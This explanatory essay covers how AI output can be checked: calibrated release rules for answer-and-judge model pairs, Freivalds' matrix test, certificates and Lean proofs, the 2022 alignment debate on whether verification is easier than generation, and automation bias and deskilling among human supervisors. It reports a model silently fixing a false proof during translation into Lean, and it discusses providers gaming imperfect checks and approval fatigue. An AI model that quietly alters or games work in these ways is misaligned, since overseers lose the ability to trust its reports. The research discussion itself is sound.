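Later events don't show whether most work was done well, so somebody has to judge it. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (November 2026), Cho and Sun proposed a way for an organisation to use a limited number of expert judgements to decide which AI answers it can release without review.

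Their method applies to a common arrangement of two models. One model answers a question, and the other scores the answer between 0 and 1 and comments on it. If the score is too low, the first model tries again. The organisation has to choose the passing score and the maximum number of attempts. If no answer passes, the question goes to a human expert.

The checking model's scores alone are a poor guide. Cho and Sun tried the method on 8,495 questions about companies' financial reports, with an error limit of 5 per cent. When they released an answer only after the checking model had given five scores in a row of at least 0.95, 5.72 per cent of the released answers still contained errors. Requiring five perfect scores in a row left almost nothing to release.

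They therefore calibrate the system before anyone uses it:

1. The organisation lists its possible rules. In the experiment there were 30, made from three passing scores and limits of one to ten attempts.
2. It runs the models on pilot questions, assigning a passing score to each question at random. Whenever an answer passes, an expert judges whether it is right.
3. For each rule, it counts the errors among the answers that the rule would have released, and calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were 5 per cent.
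4. It approves the rules for which this would be very unlikely, and uses the approved rule that releases the most answers. If it can't approve any rule, experts go on handling every question.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts judge 200 answers released under one rule and find two errors. The rule would pass, because a rule with a true error rate of 5 per cent would have only about a 0.2 per cent chance of producing two or fewer. If 30 rules are tested, the test has to be stricter than it would be for a single rule, because one bad rule among them might pass by luck.

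With the settings used in the experiment, the method guarantees at least a 90 per cent chance that the chosen rule keeps the error rate among released answers at or below 5 per cent. This holds regardless of how the two models work internally, and even if the checking model's scores are unreliable.

Cho and Sun repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of expert judgements. With 1,000 judgements, the system released an average of 2.50 per cent of answers without review, and with 5,000 it released 24.17 per cent. In both cases, about 1.2 per cent of the released answers were wrong.

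With either 1,000 or 5,000 judgements, the best rule allowed ten attempts and required one perfect score, and it released 25 per cent of the answers. With 1,000, the organisation had enough evidence to approve that rule in only 3 of the 30 repetitions, and it released nothing in the other 27. With 5,000, it approved the rule in 29, although the models had not improved. Most of the judgements had gone to answers that passed at lower scores, so they provided little evidence about the strictest rule.

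Gathering this evidence takes a lot of expert time. If judging an answer takes an expert as long as producing one, the organisation must handle about 20,000 more questions of the same kind before it has saved the time spent on 5,000 judgements. The number of judgements needed also rises steeply as the error rate approaches the limit. In one simulation with a limit of 10 per cent, a system with a 5 per cent error rate needed 600 judgements, and one with a 9 per cent error rate needed 16,300. Cho and Sun also proved that running the models more often cannot replace the experts, because two systems can behave identically in every way the organisation can observe but have different error rates.

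Like any other track record, the guarantee holds only if the two models stay exactly as they were during the calibration and the new questions come from the same mix as the pilot questions. The 5 per cent limit is an average, so the errors may be concentrated in one kind of question.

Above all, the experts must be able to recognise a wrong answer. In the experiment, the judgements came from the published answers to the questions, not from working experts. An AI tool helped correct those answers, and a researcher corrected the ambiguous cases. Cho and Sun also removed 377 questions whose right answers they could not reliably determine, which a bank could not do with real customers' questions. If a bank's experts overlooked half of the errors, a guaranteed error rate of at most 5 per cent would allow a true rate of 10 per cent, and the guarantee would not limit errors that none of the experts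 could recognise.

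## When is work easier to check than to do?

Cho and Sun's method needs experts to judge answers. Some work can be checked without experts, because a simple test catches any error with a known probability, no matter who did the work. The best-known example is matrix multiplication, which computers do constantly, for instance when running a language model.

A matrix is a table of numbers, and the ones here have n rows and n columns. Multiplying two of them, A and B, gives a third:

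```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    AB = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

Multiplying each number in the bottom row of A by the matching number in the right-hand column of B and adding the results gives the bottom right entry of AB, 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. Computing every entry this way takes n³ multiplications for n × n matrices, or a trillion when n is 10,000.

Suppose a client pays a provider to do this and receives a matrix C, which should equal AB. She could repeat the calculation, but then she would not have needed the provider. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, found a much cheaper check in the 1970s:

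1. Toss a coin n times and write the results as a column r of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result. This gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two results differ.

If C is right, the results always agree, because A(Br) is the same as (AB)r. The test therefore never rejects a correct answer. Now suppose the provider returned 51 where the 50 should be. With two coins there are four equally likely columns:

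| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Agree |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Agree |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Differ |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Differ |

Half of the columns expose the error, and at least half would expose any error in a matrix of any size. To see why, let D be the difference AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry d, say in row i and column j. Row i of Dr is then d × r_j + s, where s depends only on the other coins. Suppose the client tosses coin j last. Row i comes to s if the coin gives 0, and to s + d if it gives 1. These can't both be zero, so at least one of the two outcomes exposes the error.

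A wrong matrix therefore passes one round with a probability of at most 1/2. The probability that it passes 20 rounds, with new coin flips each time, is at most (1/2)^20, about one in a million. Each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes about 3n² steps. For matrices with 10,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 6 billion steps, less than a hundredth of the number needed to multiply the matrices by the ordinary method.

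The probability depends only on the client's coin tosses, so, unlike a track record, this test works equally well on a new, careless or dishonest provider. The client has to toss the coins after she receives C, because a provider who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the right-hand column and still pass.

### How much harder is the doing?

The comparison with n³ overstates the test's advantage, because there are faster ways to multiply. Computer scientists use ω for the smallest exponent such that very large matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω arithmetic operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected ω to be 2, which would make multiplying hardly any harder than checking.

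On 24 November 2026, OpenAI claimed to have proved that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). If the proof is correct, multiplying two large n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations even with the best possible method, while checking the product takes about n². The ratio between the two would grow with the fourth root of n, and no future method could eliminate it.

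The theorem concerns arithmetic circuits, which are fixed sequences of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. They operate on each entry as a whole number, fraction or other quantity, without access to its digits. Real computers work on bits. The computer scientist William Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that nobody has proved the same limit for circuits that work on bits, though experts expect it to hold.

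For matrices of ordinary size, the proven gap is also much smaller than the practical one. OpenAI's paper shows that multiplying takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Counted the same way, 20 rounds of Freivalds' test take 20n², since multiplying by a column of zeros and ones requires only additions. The minimum for multiplying exceeds this only when n is greater than 40⁴, or about 2.6 million rows. Below that size, checking takes less work because the multiplication methods people use require far more operations than the minimum.

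### Answers that come with evidence

Freivalds' test needs only the answer from the provider, but for many other jobs the client can also ask for evidence. *Certifying algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer, 2011) describes algorithms that return an answer together with a certificate, which a simple program can use to check that this particular answer is right. Mehlhorn and Näher had learned the value of this when a user of their software library sent them a network and a drawing of it in which no lines crossed. Their program had classified the network as impossible to draw that way.

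Suppose a healthcare practice wants to divide its staff into two shifts, and certain pairs of people must not work together. Draw a dot for each person and a line between each forbidden pair. The practice needs to colour every dot red or blue so that no line joins two dots of the same colour.

If a colouring exists, the provider can return it, and the client only has to check that the two ends of each line have different colours. A "no" without evidence would be harder to accept, because 50 people can be coloured in more than a thousand trillion ways. But the provider can support a "no" by pointing out an odd cycle. Suppose Ana can't work with Ben, nor Ben with Carla, Carla with Dev, Dev with Eve, or Eve with Ana. If Ana is red, Ben must be blue, Carla red, Dev blue and Eve red, which puts Eve on the same shift as Ana. The client only needs to check that all five lines are in her drawing.

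A theorem guarantees that every network without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle, so an honest provider can always supply one or the other as a certificate. The client can check it without knowing the theorem. If a bug in the provider's program causes a wrong answer, the certificate will be false or missing, and she will notice. But the check covers only the problem as drawn. If someone forgot to draw the line between Ben and Eve, a valid colouring may still put them on the same shift.

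Some answers have no known short certificate. A delivery firm can easily check that a proposed route visits all its customers in under 300 kilometres, but nobody knows a general way to give short evidence that no shorter route exists. Nor has anyone proved that finding a good route must be much harder than checking one. This is a form of the P versus NP question, the central open problem of computer science. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) describes this counterpart in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* as a long-recognised warm-up for P versus NP. Most experts believe that finding is harder than checking, and everyday experience with routes, timetables and sudokus supports this view.

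### Checking a proof without trusting its author

A mathematical proof can also serve as a certificate if it is detailed enough. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs have so many steps that a computer usually checks them.

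Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author writes definitions, a theorem and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows one of a fixed set of rules. For example, if the author has proved P and that P implies Q, the kernel accepts Q. The author can use other software to find the steps, and that software doesn't have to be reliable, because the kernel will reject a bad step.

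Proof-checking software lets people accept a proof from a source they would not otherwise trust. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" and give a fluid infinite speed. Quanta Magazine reported that the check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result. They could judge it true without knowing how the agents had worked or whether some had made mistakes along the way.

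A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through, so one defence is to check the proof with several kernels. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how an outside group rebuilt the formal proof of the matrix result and ran it through two kernels written in different programming languages, C++ and Rust. Both accepted it. Two kernels could share a mistake, as the programs by Knight and Leveson's students did, but each kernel is small enough for people to study closely.

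OpenAI's October release of mathematical results gives some idea of what formal checking adds. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release covered 372 problems and that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers. Maier reports that all three were in algebraic geometry and contained a sign error, and that none had a formal proof.

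### What people still have to read

The kernel establishes that the theorem written in Lean is true. Somebody still has to check that it is the theorem people have in mind, and Gasarch (2026) warns in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that it may not be. A formal statement can mislead a reader who doesn't know the language's conventions. Lean's standard library, for instance, defines any number divided by zero as zero, so "1/x is never greater than 5" is true in Lean when x is zero.

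Reading the statement is much less work than reading the proof. The written proof of the matrix result runs to 111 pages, but Maier found the file with the formal statement short and readable. The file defines the permitted operations, counts each as one unit, and states that the exponent is 9/4. It leaves out division, which the written theorem allows, but this matters little because Strassen proved in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields such as the rational numbers. The formal proof doesn't cover the lower bound of n^2.25/2 for matrices of a given size, so anybody who uses that bound is relying on the written proof.

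A written proof may also be wrong even when the kernel accepts its translation into Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT-6 a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, along with a false proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². They asked the model to translate the proof into Lean. It silently corrected the mistake and returned a valid proof, so a user who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

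Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. At one point, the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the formal proof needs five and so establishes less. They accept that the theorem is true and do not argue that the written version is wrong. But a mathematician who borrows the four-derivative bound would be using a result that the kernel never checked.

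### A true theorem that nobody understands

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI could now solve such problems but said that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, which others then spent years simplifying and teaching. They feared that a flood of true-or-false answers would bring solutions without those ideas.

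A person can check every step of a proof and still not understand it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student in 1985 on a manuscript by Johan Håstad, until every step seemed right. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow had none.

The matrix paper is a newer example. One of its intermediate results, about circuits that decide whether all the items in a list are different, implies that the size of such a circuit must grow faster than the length of the list. This settles a question that had been open since the 1970s. OpenAI had excellent reasons to believe its theorem, but according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, nobody there had noticed this consequence, and two outside researchers pointed it out after publication.

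Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argued that its form keeps changing. The classification of finite simple groups already takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, and interpreting what an AI system produces may likewise take a whole community. This may be right, but a community will do that interpreting only if enough people still want to.

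How much the complaint matters depends on what the client wanted. A company that needs a fast way to multiply matrices can use one that nobody understands, just as Weber's passenger can ride the streetcar without knowing how it works. But a mathematician who hoped to learn why solutions to fluid equations blow up has received only part of what she wanted.

### Tests, proofs and compilers

Programs seldom come with a proof that they are correct. Programmers usually test a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right ones. Each test covers only one input, and a program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. In formal verification, programmers instead prove that the program meets its specification on every input, and a proof checker can check the proof.

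A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a machine can run, so a compiler bug can break a correct program. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in France, comes with a machine-checked proof that its main stages of translation produce a program that behaves as the original prescribes.

Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr wrote a tool that generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and looked for differences in output. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the compilers' developers. Every compiler they tried, including some that programmers worldwide had used for years, sometimes crashed and sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

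They also found bugs in CompCert, but in the parts that the proof did not cover. Some were in an early stage that nobody had verified. Others arose because CompCert's formal description of a processor omitted the 16-bit limit on a field in an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction with a number too large to fit, which another program caught. The verified stages had none of the errors found in the corresponding parts of other compilers. After CompCert's developers had fixed the early bugs, Yang and colleagues spent about six years of computer time looking for wrong code from it and found none.

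Yang and colleagues' method relied on agreement between compilers, so it would have missed any error that all of them shared. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to worry about such errors, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. Perhaps compilers differ more in design than programs that students write to one specification, or perhaps compilers can go wrong in so many ways that two rarely go wrong in the same way.

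Compilers suit verification unusually well because their task is fairly clear. The language has a written standard, and the translation has to preserve the meaning of the code. If a payroll program ignores extra pay for night shifts, CompCert will translate the mistake faithfully and the employees will still be underpaid. To verify the payroll program itself, somebody would have to state the pay rules precisely, including those the client never thought to mention.

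AI may make it much easier to prove that software meets its specification. Agents that can write a formal proof about fluids can probably write one about wages too. Most of the remaining work would then be writing the right specification, and a client who can't read code will probably find formal logic no easier. She could still check examples of what the specification implies, such as the pay for a nurse who works from ten at night until six in the morning.

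### Is checking easier in general?

Matrices, shift plans and formal proofs all have an exact standard of correctness. People disagree about whether work without such a standard is also easier to check than to do. Several researchers debated this in 2022 because some plans for making AI safe depend on the answer.

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is easier than producing it in many fields. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and reviewers spend far less time on a scientific paper than its authors did. He also pointed out that employers would gain little from hiring people if judging an employee's work took as long as doing it.

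Some of these examples are stronger than others. The rules of a sport define who is winning, and someone keeps score. A smartphone buyer can judge the screen and battery within a week but can't tell whether the phone leaks her messages. The employer's case resembles the car owner's, and Schneider's undercover visits showed how badly owners fare when they can see only that the car runs.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, gave a harder example, the design of ciphers. He thought that recognising a good cipher, or an attack on one, was clearly easier than coming up with it. Wei Dai, a programmer who wrote a widely used cryptographic library, answered that this comparison covered only the last stage of the work. Cryptographers had to spend decades learning what kinds of attack to worry about before anyone could judge AES, the cipher that protects most internet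 traffic, and nobody has yet proved it secure. Dai guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort as that earlier research.

Both seem to be right, but about different kinds of work. Once people in a field know what to look for, checking can be easy, as it is for a mechanic with a gauge. Finding out what to look for may take more work than the design did, and a client who commissions something new may have to do that work herself.

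*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), an essay by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that checking work is not always easier than doing it. Computer programs are a clear example. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A client who asks for a program that stops may therefore receive one she can't check, unless she accepts only programs that come with a proof that they stop. Certifying algorithms and Lean are useful in large part because they make the provider responsible for making the work checkable.

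### One hose or two

Wentworth's best-known example is the portable air conditioner, which stands in the room and blows hot air out of the window through a hose. A model with one hose draws that air from the room, so warm outside air leaks in through gaps around doors and windows to replace it, undoing some of the cooling. A model with two hoses avoids this problem by drawing the air from outside instead.

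Wentworth noticed that Amazon customers gave excellent ratings to portable air conditioners with one hose, and he concluded that thousands of buyers could miss a serious flaw. They could feel the cold air coming out of the machine but didn't notice the warm air leaking in elsewhere. Christiano replied that Wentworth was exaggerating the flaw. He thought the loss of efficiency was moderate and that a buyer might sensibly accept it for a cheaper and simpler machine.

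The loss depends heavily on the weather. Suppose, with invented but realistic numbers, that a machine removes 3 kilowatts of heat from a room at 25°C and blows 400 cubic metres of air an hour out of the window. If it is 30°C outside, the air that leaks in brings back about 0.7 kilowatts of heat, which offsets 22 per cent of the cooling. At 35°C it brings back 1.3 kilowatts, or 44 per cent.

Wentworth published his predictions before testing this. He improvised a second hose for an air conditioner that had only one, ran it both ways and compared the temperature in the room with the temperature outside. The room stayed cooler relative to the outdoors with two hoses than with one. The air conditioner also cooled the room with one hose, though, so its satisfied owners were right that it worked.

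This confirmed the flaw, but it couldn't settle the wider argument. An owner compares her room with how hot it was before she bought the machine. To notice the flaw, she would have to compare it with how cool a second hose would make it, which most people wouldn't think to do. Wentworth's example holds in that respect. But one person measured the effect with a thermometer and some cardboard, which is much easier than designing an air conditioner. The US Department of Energy's test method for these machines also counts the heat that leaks in, so a buyer who compares official ratings can account for the flaw without knowing about it.

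### Some good work or no bad work

Wentworth also made a more abstract argument. Of all the possible ten-page proposals that would look good to a given reader, only a tiny fraction should actually be good, because being good is a demanding extra condition. A provider that aims only to please the reader will therefore almost always deliver a proposal that looks good but isn't.

Christiano objected that the same argument would apply to proposals by people, and much of the persuasive work that people produce is not worthless. Providers arrive at proposals by some process rather than picking at random from everything that would look good, and for many jobs the easiest way to look good is to do the work well. He granted that fooling a reader who has little time is obviously easier than doing the work well. When informed critics can look for flaws at length, he expected good work to become easier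 than fooling them quite quickly, depending on the kind of work. Wentworth answered that an author who knows how she produced her own proposal can trust that process, but the reader sees only the output.

In the same discussion, Leike distinguished two things that "evaluation is easier" can mean. A client may be able to recognise some good work, or she may be able to avoid ever accepting bad work. He thought avoiding all bad work was much harder, and he doubted that people could do it unaided for AI alignment research.

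Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider submits 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good. One client accepts 95 of the good designs but also 5 per cent of the bad ones, so 45 of the 140 designs she accepts are bad. A stricter client accepts only 20 of the good designs and none of the bad ones. If a bad design could ruin a client, the stricter one is far better off, even though she rejects most of the good work. Leike pointed out that a client who rejects good work can make up for it by asking an AI system for more.

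Asking for new submissions is risky when the check is imperfect. If each bad design has a 1 per cent chance of getting past the client, and the provider keeps submitting new ones until one passes, there is a 95 per cent chance that she will accept one within 300 attempts. A provider that learns from her rejections will succeed sooner. With 20 rounds of Freivalds' test, using new random choices each time, the chance that any of 300 wrong matrices would pass is less than one in 3,000, and the provider would learn nothing from the rejections that could improve its odds.

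## Why do people miss the errors of machines they supervise?

Even a good check fails if the person responsible for it has stopped paying attention. And most work has no equivalent of Freivalds' test, so organisations often assign someone to watch the machine and step in when it goes wrong. Psychologists found problems with this arrangement in factories and aircraft long before there were AI agents to supervise.

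### What automation leaves for people to do

In the classic account of these problems, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered a designer who sees human operators as unreliable and inefficient and therefore automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and they have to take over when the automation fails. These are the hardest parts of the job, and the operators no longer do the easy parts that used to keep them in practice.

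Suppose the temperature in a chemical plant starts to drift and an operator has to correct it by hand. An operator who does this every day can bring it smoothly to its new level with a few small adjustments, but one who hasn't done it for a year may overshoot repeatedly in both directions. She then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from her own corrections. She also knows little about what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for its behaviour, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

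Automated plants in the early 1980s still had operators who had learned the work by doing it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants depended on these operators' skills, which later generations would never acquire. Classroom teaching would not give them these skills, because people understand and remember little of what they never put into practice.

An operator who only has to watch and call for help has trouble staying attentive. Vigilance studies have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't guarantee their attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

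Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell a wrong decision from a right one that she would not have thought of. Her employer still expects her to catch the wrong ones. Many clients of AI agents are in this position from the start because they never had the skill to do the work themselves.

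### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Complacency is the loss of attention that sets in after a machine has worked well for a long time. Complacent supervisors don't look at the gauges, but automation bias can lead even someone who does look to trust the machine's output instead.

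The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Eighty students flew simulated flights, watching several gauges while doing other tasks. Half of them had a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention and told them what to do. The researchers explained that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

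Sometimes the aid stayed silent when a gauge needed a response. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of these events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. In the spot-check formula, the aid cut the share of errors they recognised from 97 to 59 per cent. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed the advice about 65 per cent of the time. The students were not pilots and no lives were at stake, but the screen showed everything they needed to avoid these mistakes.

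Rare errors are also harder to notice than common ones. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which people looked for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did.

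If the same rates applied to an AI agent's work, its supervisor would catch a smaller share of its errors as the agent improved. If the agent got one payslip in ten wrong, 1.6 per cent of all payslips would still be wrong after the client checked them. If it got one in 100 wrong, 0.3 per cent would be. The agent's error rate would have fallen tenfold, but the number of errors reaching employees would have fallen only about fivefold. The client should still prefer the better agent, but she should not assume that her own checking is as effective as it used to be.

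Many AI agents stop to ask for permission before they act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users see so many of these requests that they no longer pay close attention to what they are approving.

### Supervising a car

Partly automated cars give ordinary people the job that Bainbridge described. The car steers, brakes and keeps its distance, and the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Waymo's robotaxis are different, since nobody sits behind the wheel.

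In March 2018 an Uber test car with self-driving software killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit in the driver's seat and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at a phone and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The board called this a typical effect of automation complacency and also criticised Uber for supervising its operators inadequately.

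NHTSA found the same pattern among private drivers in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. It reviewed 956 reported crashes and sorted 467 of them by type. In 211, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Thirteen crashes involved one or more deaths. For 109 crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19.

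These figures show that some drivers had stopped watching, but not how often this happens, because they don't include the journeys that ended safely. Researchers at IIHS came closer to measuring this in 2024, when they recorded 14 first-time Autopilot users driving a Tesla for a month. Over more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention. They soon learned to satisfy the warning system by responding earlier, and the number of warnings that escalated fell by 64 per cent after the first week. But they also spent more time looking away or doing other things between warnings.

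### Why a zip seems simpler than it is

A supervisor may be less careful if she overestimates how well she understands a machine. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people often do overestimate their understanding. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), they asked 16 graduate students to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and fell further when they tried to answer a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, such as how to pick a lock.

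Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In later experiments in the same paper, they found it in other groups too. It was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and did not appear for procedures, such as how to bake a cake. People seem fairly good at judging whether they know a capital, perhaps because they can try to recall it, but they seldom try to explain how a zip works.

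People may miss these errors partly because they confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it does it. Almost everyone knows that pulling the slider closes a zip, but far fewer could explain how the slider forces the two rows of teeth together at an angle so that they lock. Because a zip's parts are visible, its owner may also mistake being able to work out the mechanism while looking at it for already knowing how it works.

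A client under this illusion believes she understands her payroll program, so she sees no need to test it. An agent's fluent summary of its own work could strengthen that belief, though Rozenblit and Keil did not test such summaries. The client could try writing down how the program calculates pay for a night shift that crosses midnight at the end of the month, then start checking where she gets stuck.

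### Skill that fades

Bainbridge's fear about lost skill is now a practical question in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would otherwise turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. An analysis of 20 randomised trials found that these systems raised the share of examinations in which doctors detected an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points.

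*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that the same doctors performed without AI before and after they began working with it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system at the end of 2021, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the system was on. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) during the three months before the system was introduced and 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) during the three months after. The patients were slightly younger in the second period, which would lower the rate, but a decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

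A comparison of two periods cannot show that AI caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. He also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill within three months. They might instead have changed their habits. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season or the mix of patients could have contributed.

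A Norwegian trial supports the idea that habits changed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, but after its removal their rate did not differ significantly from where it began.

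The Polish doctors were alternating between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. A doctor used to seeing a box around each suspicious spot may search less carefully on a day without them, but may start searching carefully again once the boxes have gone for good. However, the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a lasting effect. Its results for experienced doctors are statistically compatible with a drop from 28 to about 23 per cent, and it did not count the smallest polyps.

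### Skill that never forms

Beginners face a different risk, that of never acquiring the skill that supervision requires. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this at the AI company Anthropic with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A random half could use an AI assistant, which would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

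The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a supervisor most needs. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without the assistant learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time either, although four of the 26 people without it failed to finish.

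Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found that much depended on how people had used the assistant:

| How the programmer used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
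| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more able, so the table doesn't prove that asking such questions would help everyone. The experiment also lasted only about an hour and used GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024. A modern agent leaves the user with less to do, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from it.

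Evidence over longer periods is thinner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, skill grew more slowly when there were stronger signs that AI was replacing practice, but this was not true of those who had qualified for major international contests. These competitors may have used AI to practise more effectively, or they may have been people who would have kept practising anyway. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that nobody yet knows whether AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Companies' records of AI use cover millions of people but show what they produced, not what they learned, and the experiments that measure learning are small.

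### A model that predicts its own rule

With an AI agent, people can produce impressive-looking work that they do not understand. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 professionals at a large technology company to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, and to present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation. An employer had used this task to hire data scientists. The participants were five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. Everyone had 30 minutes and the same AI agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

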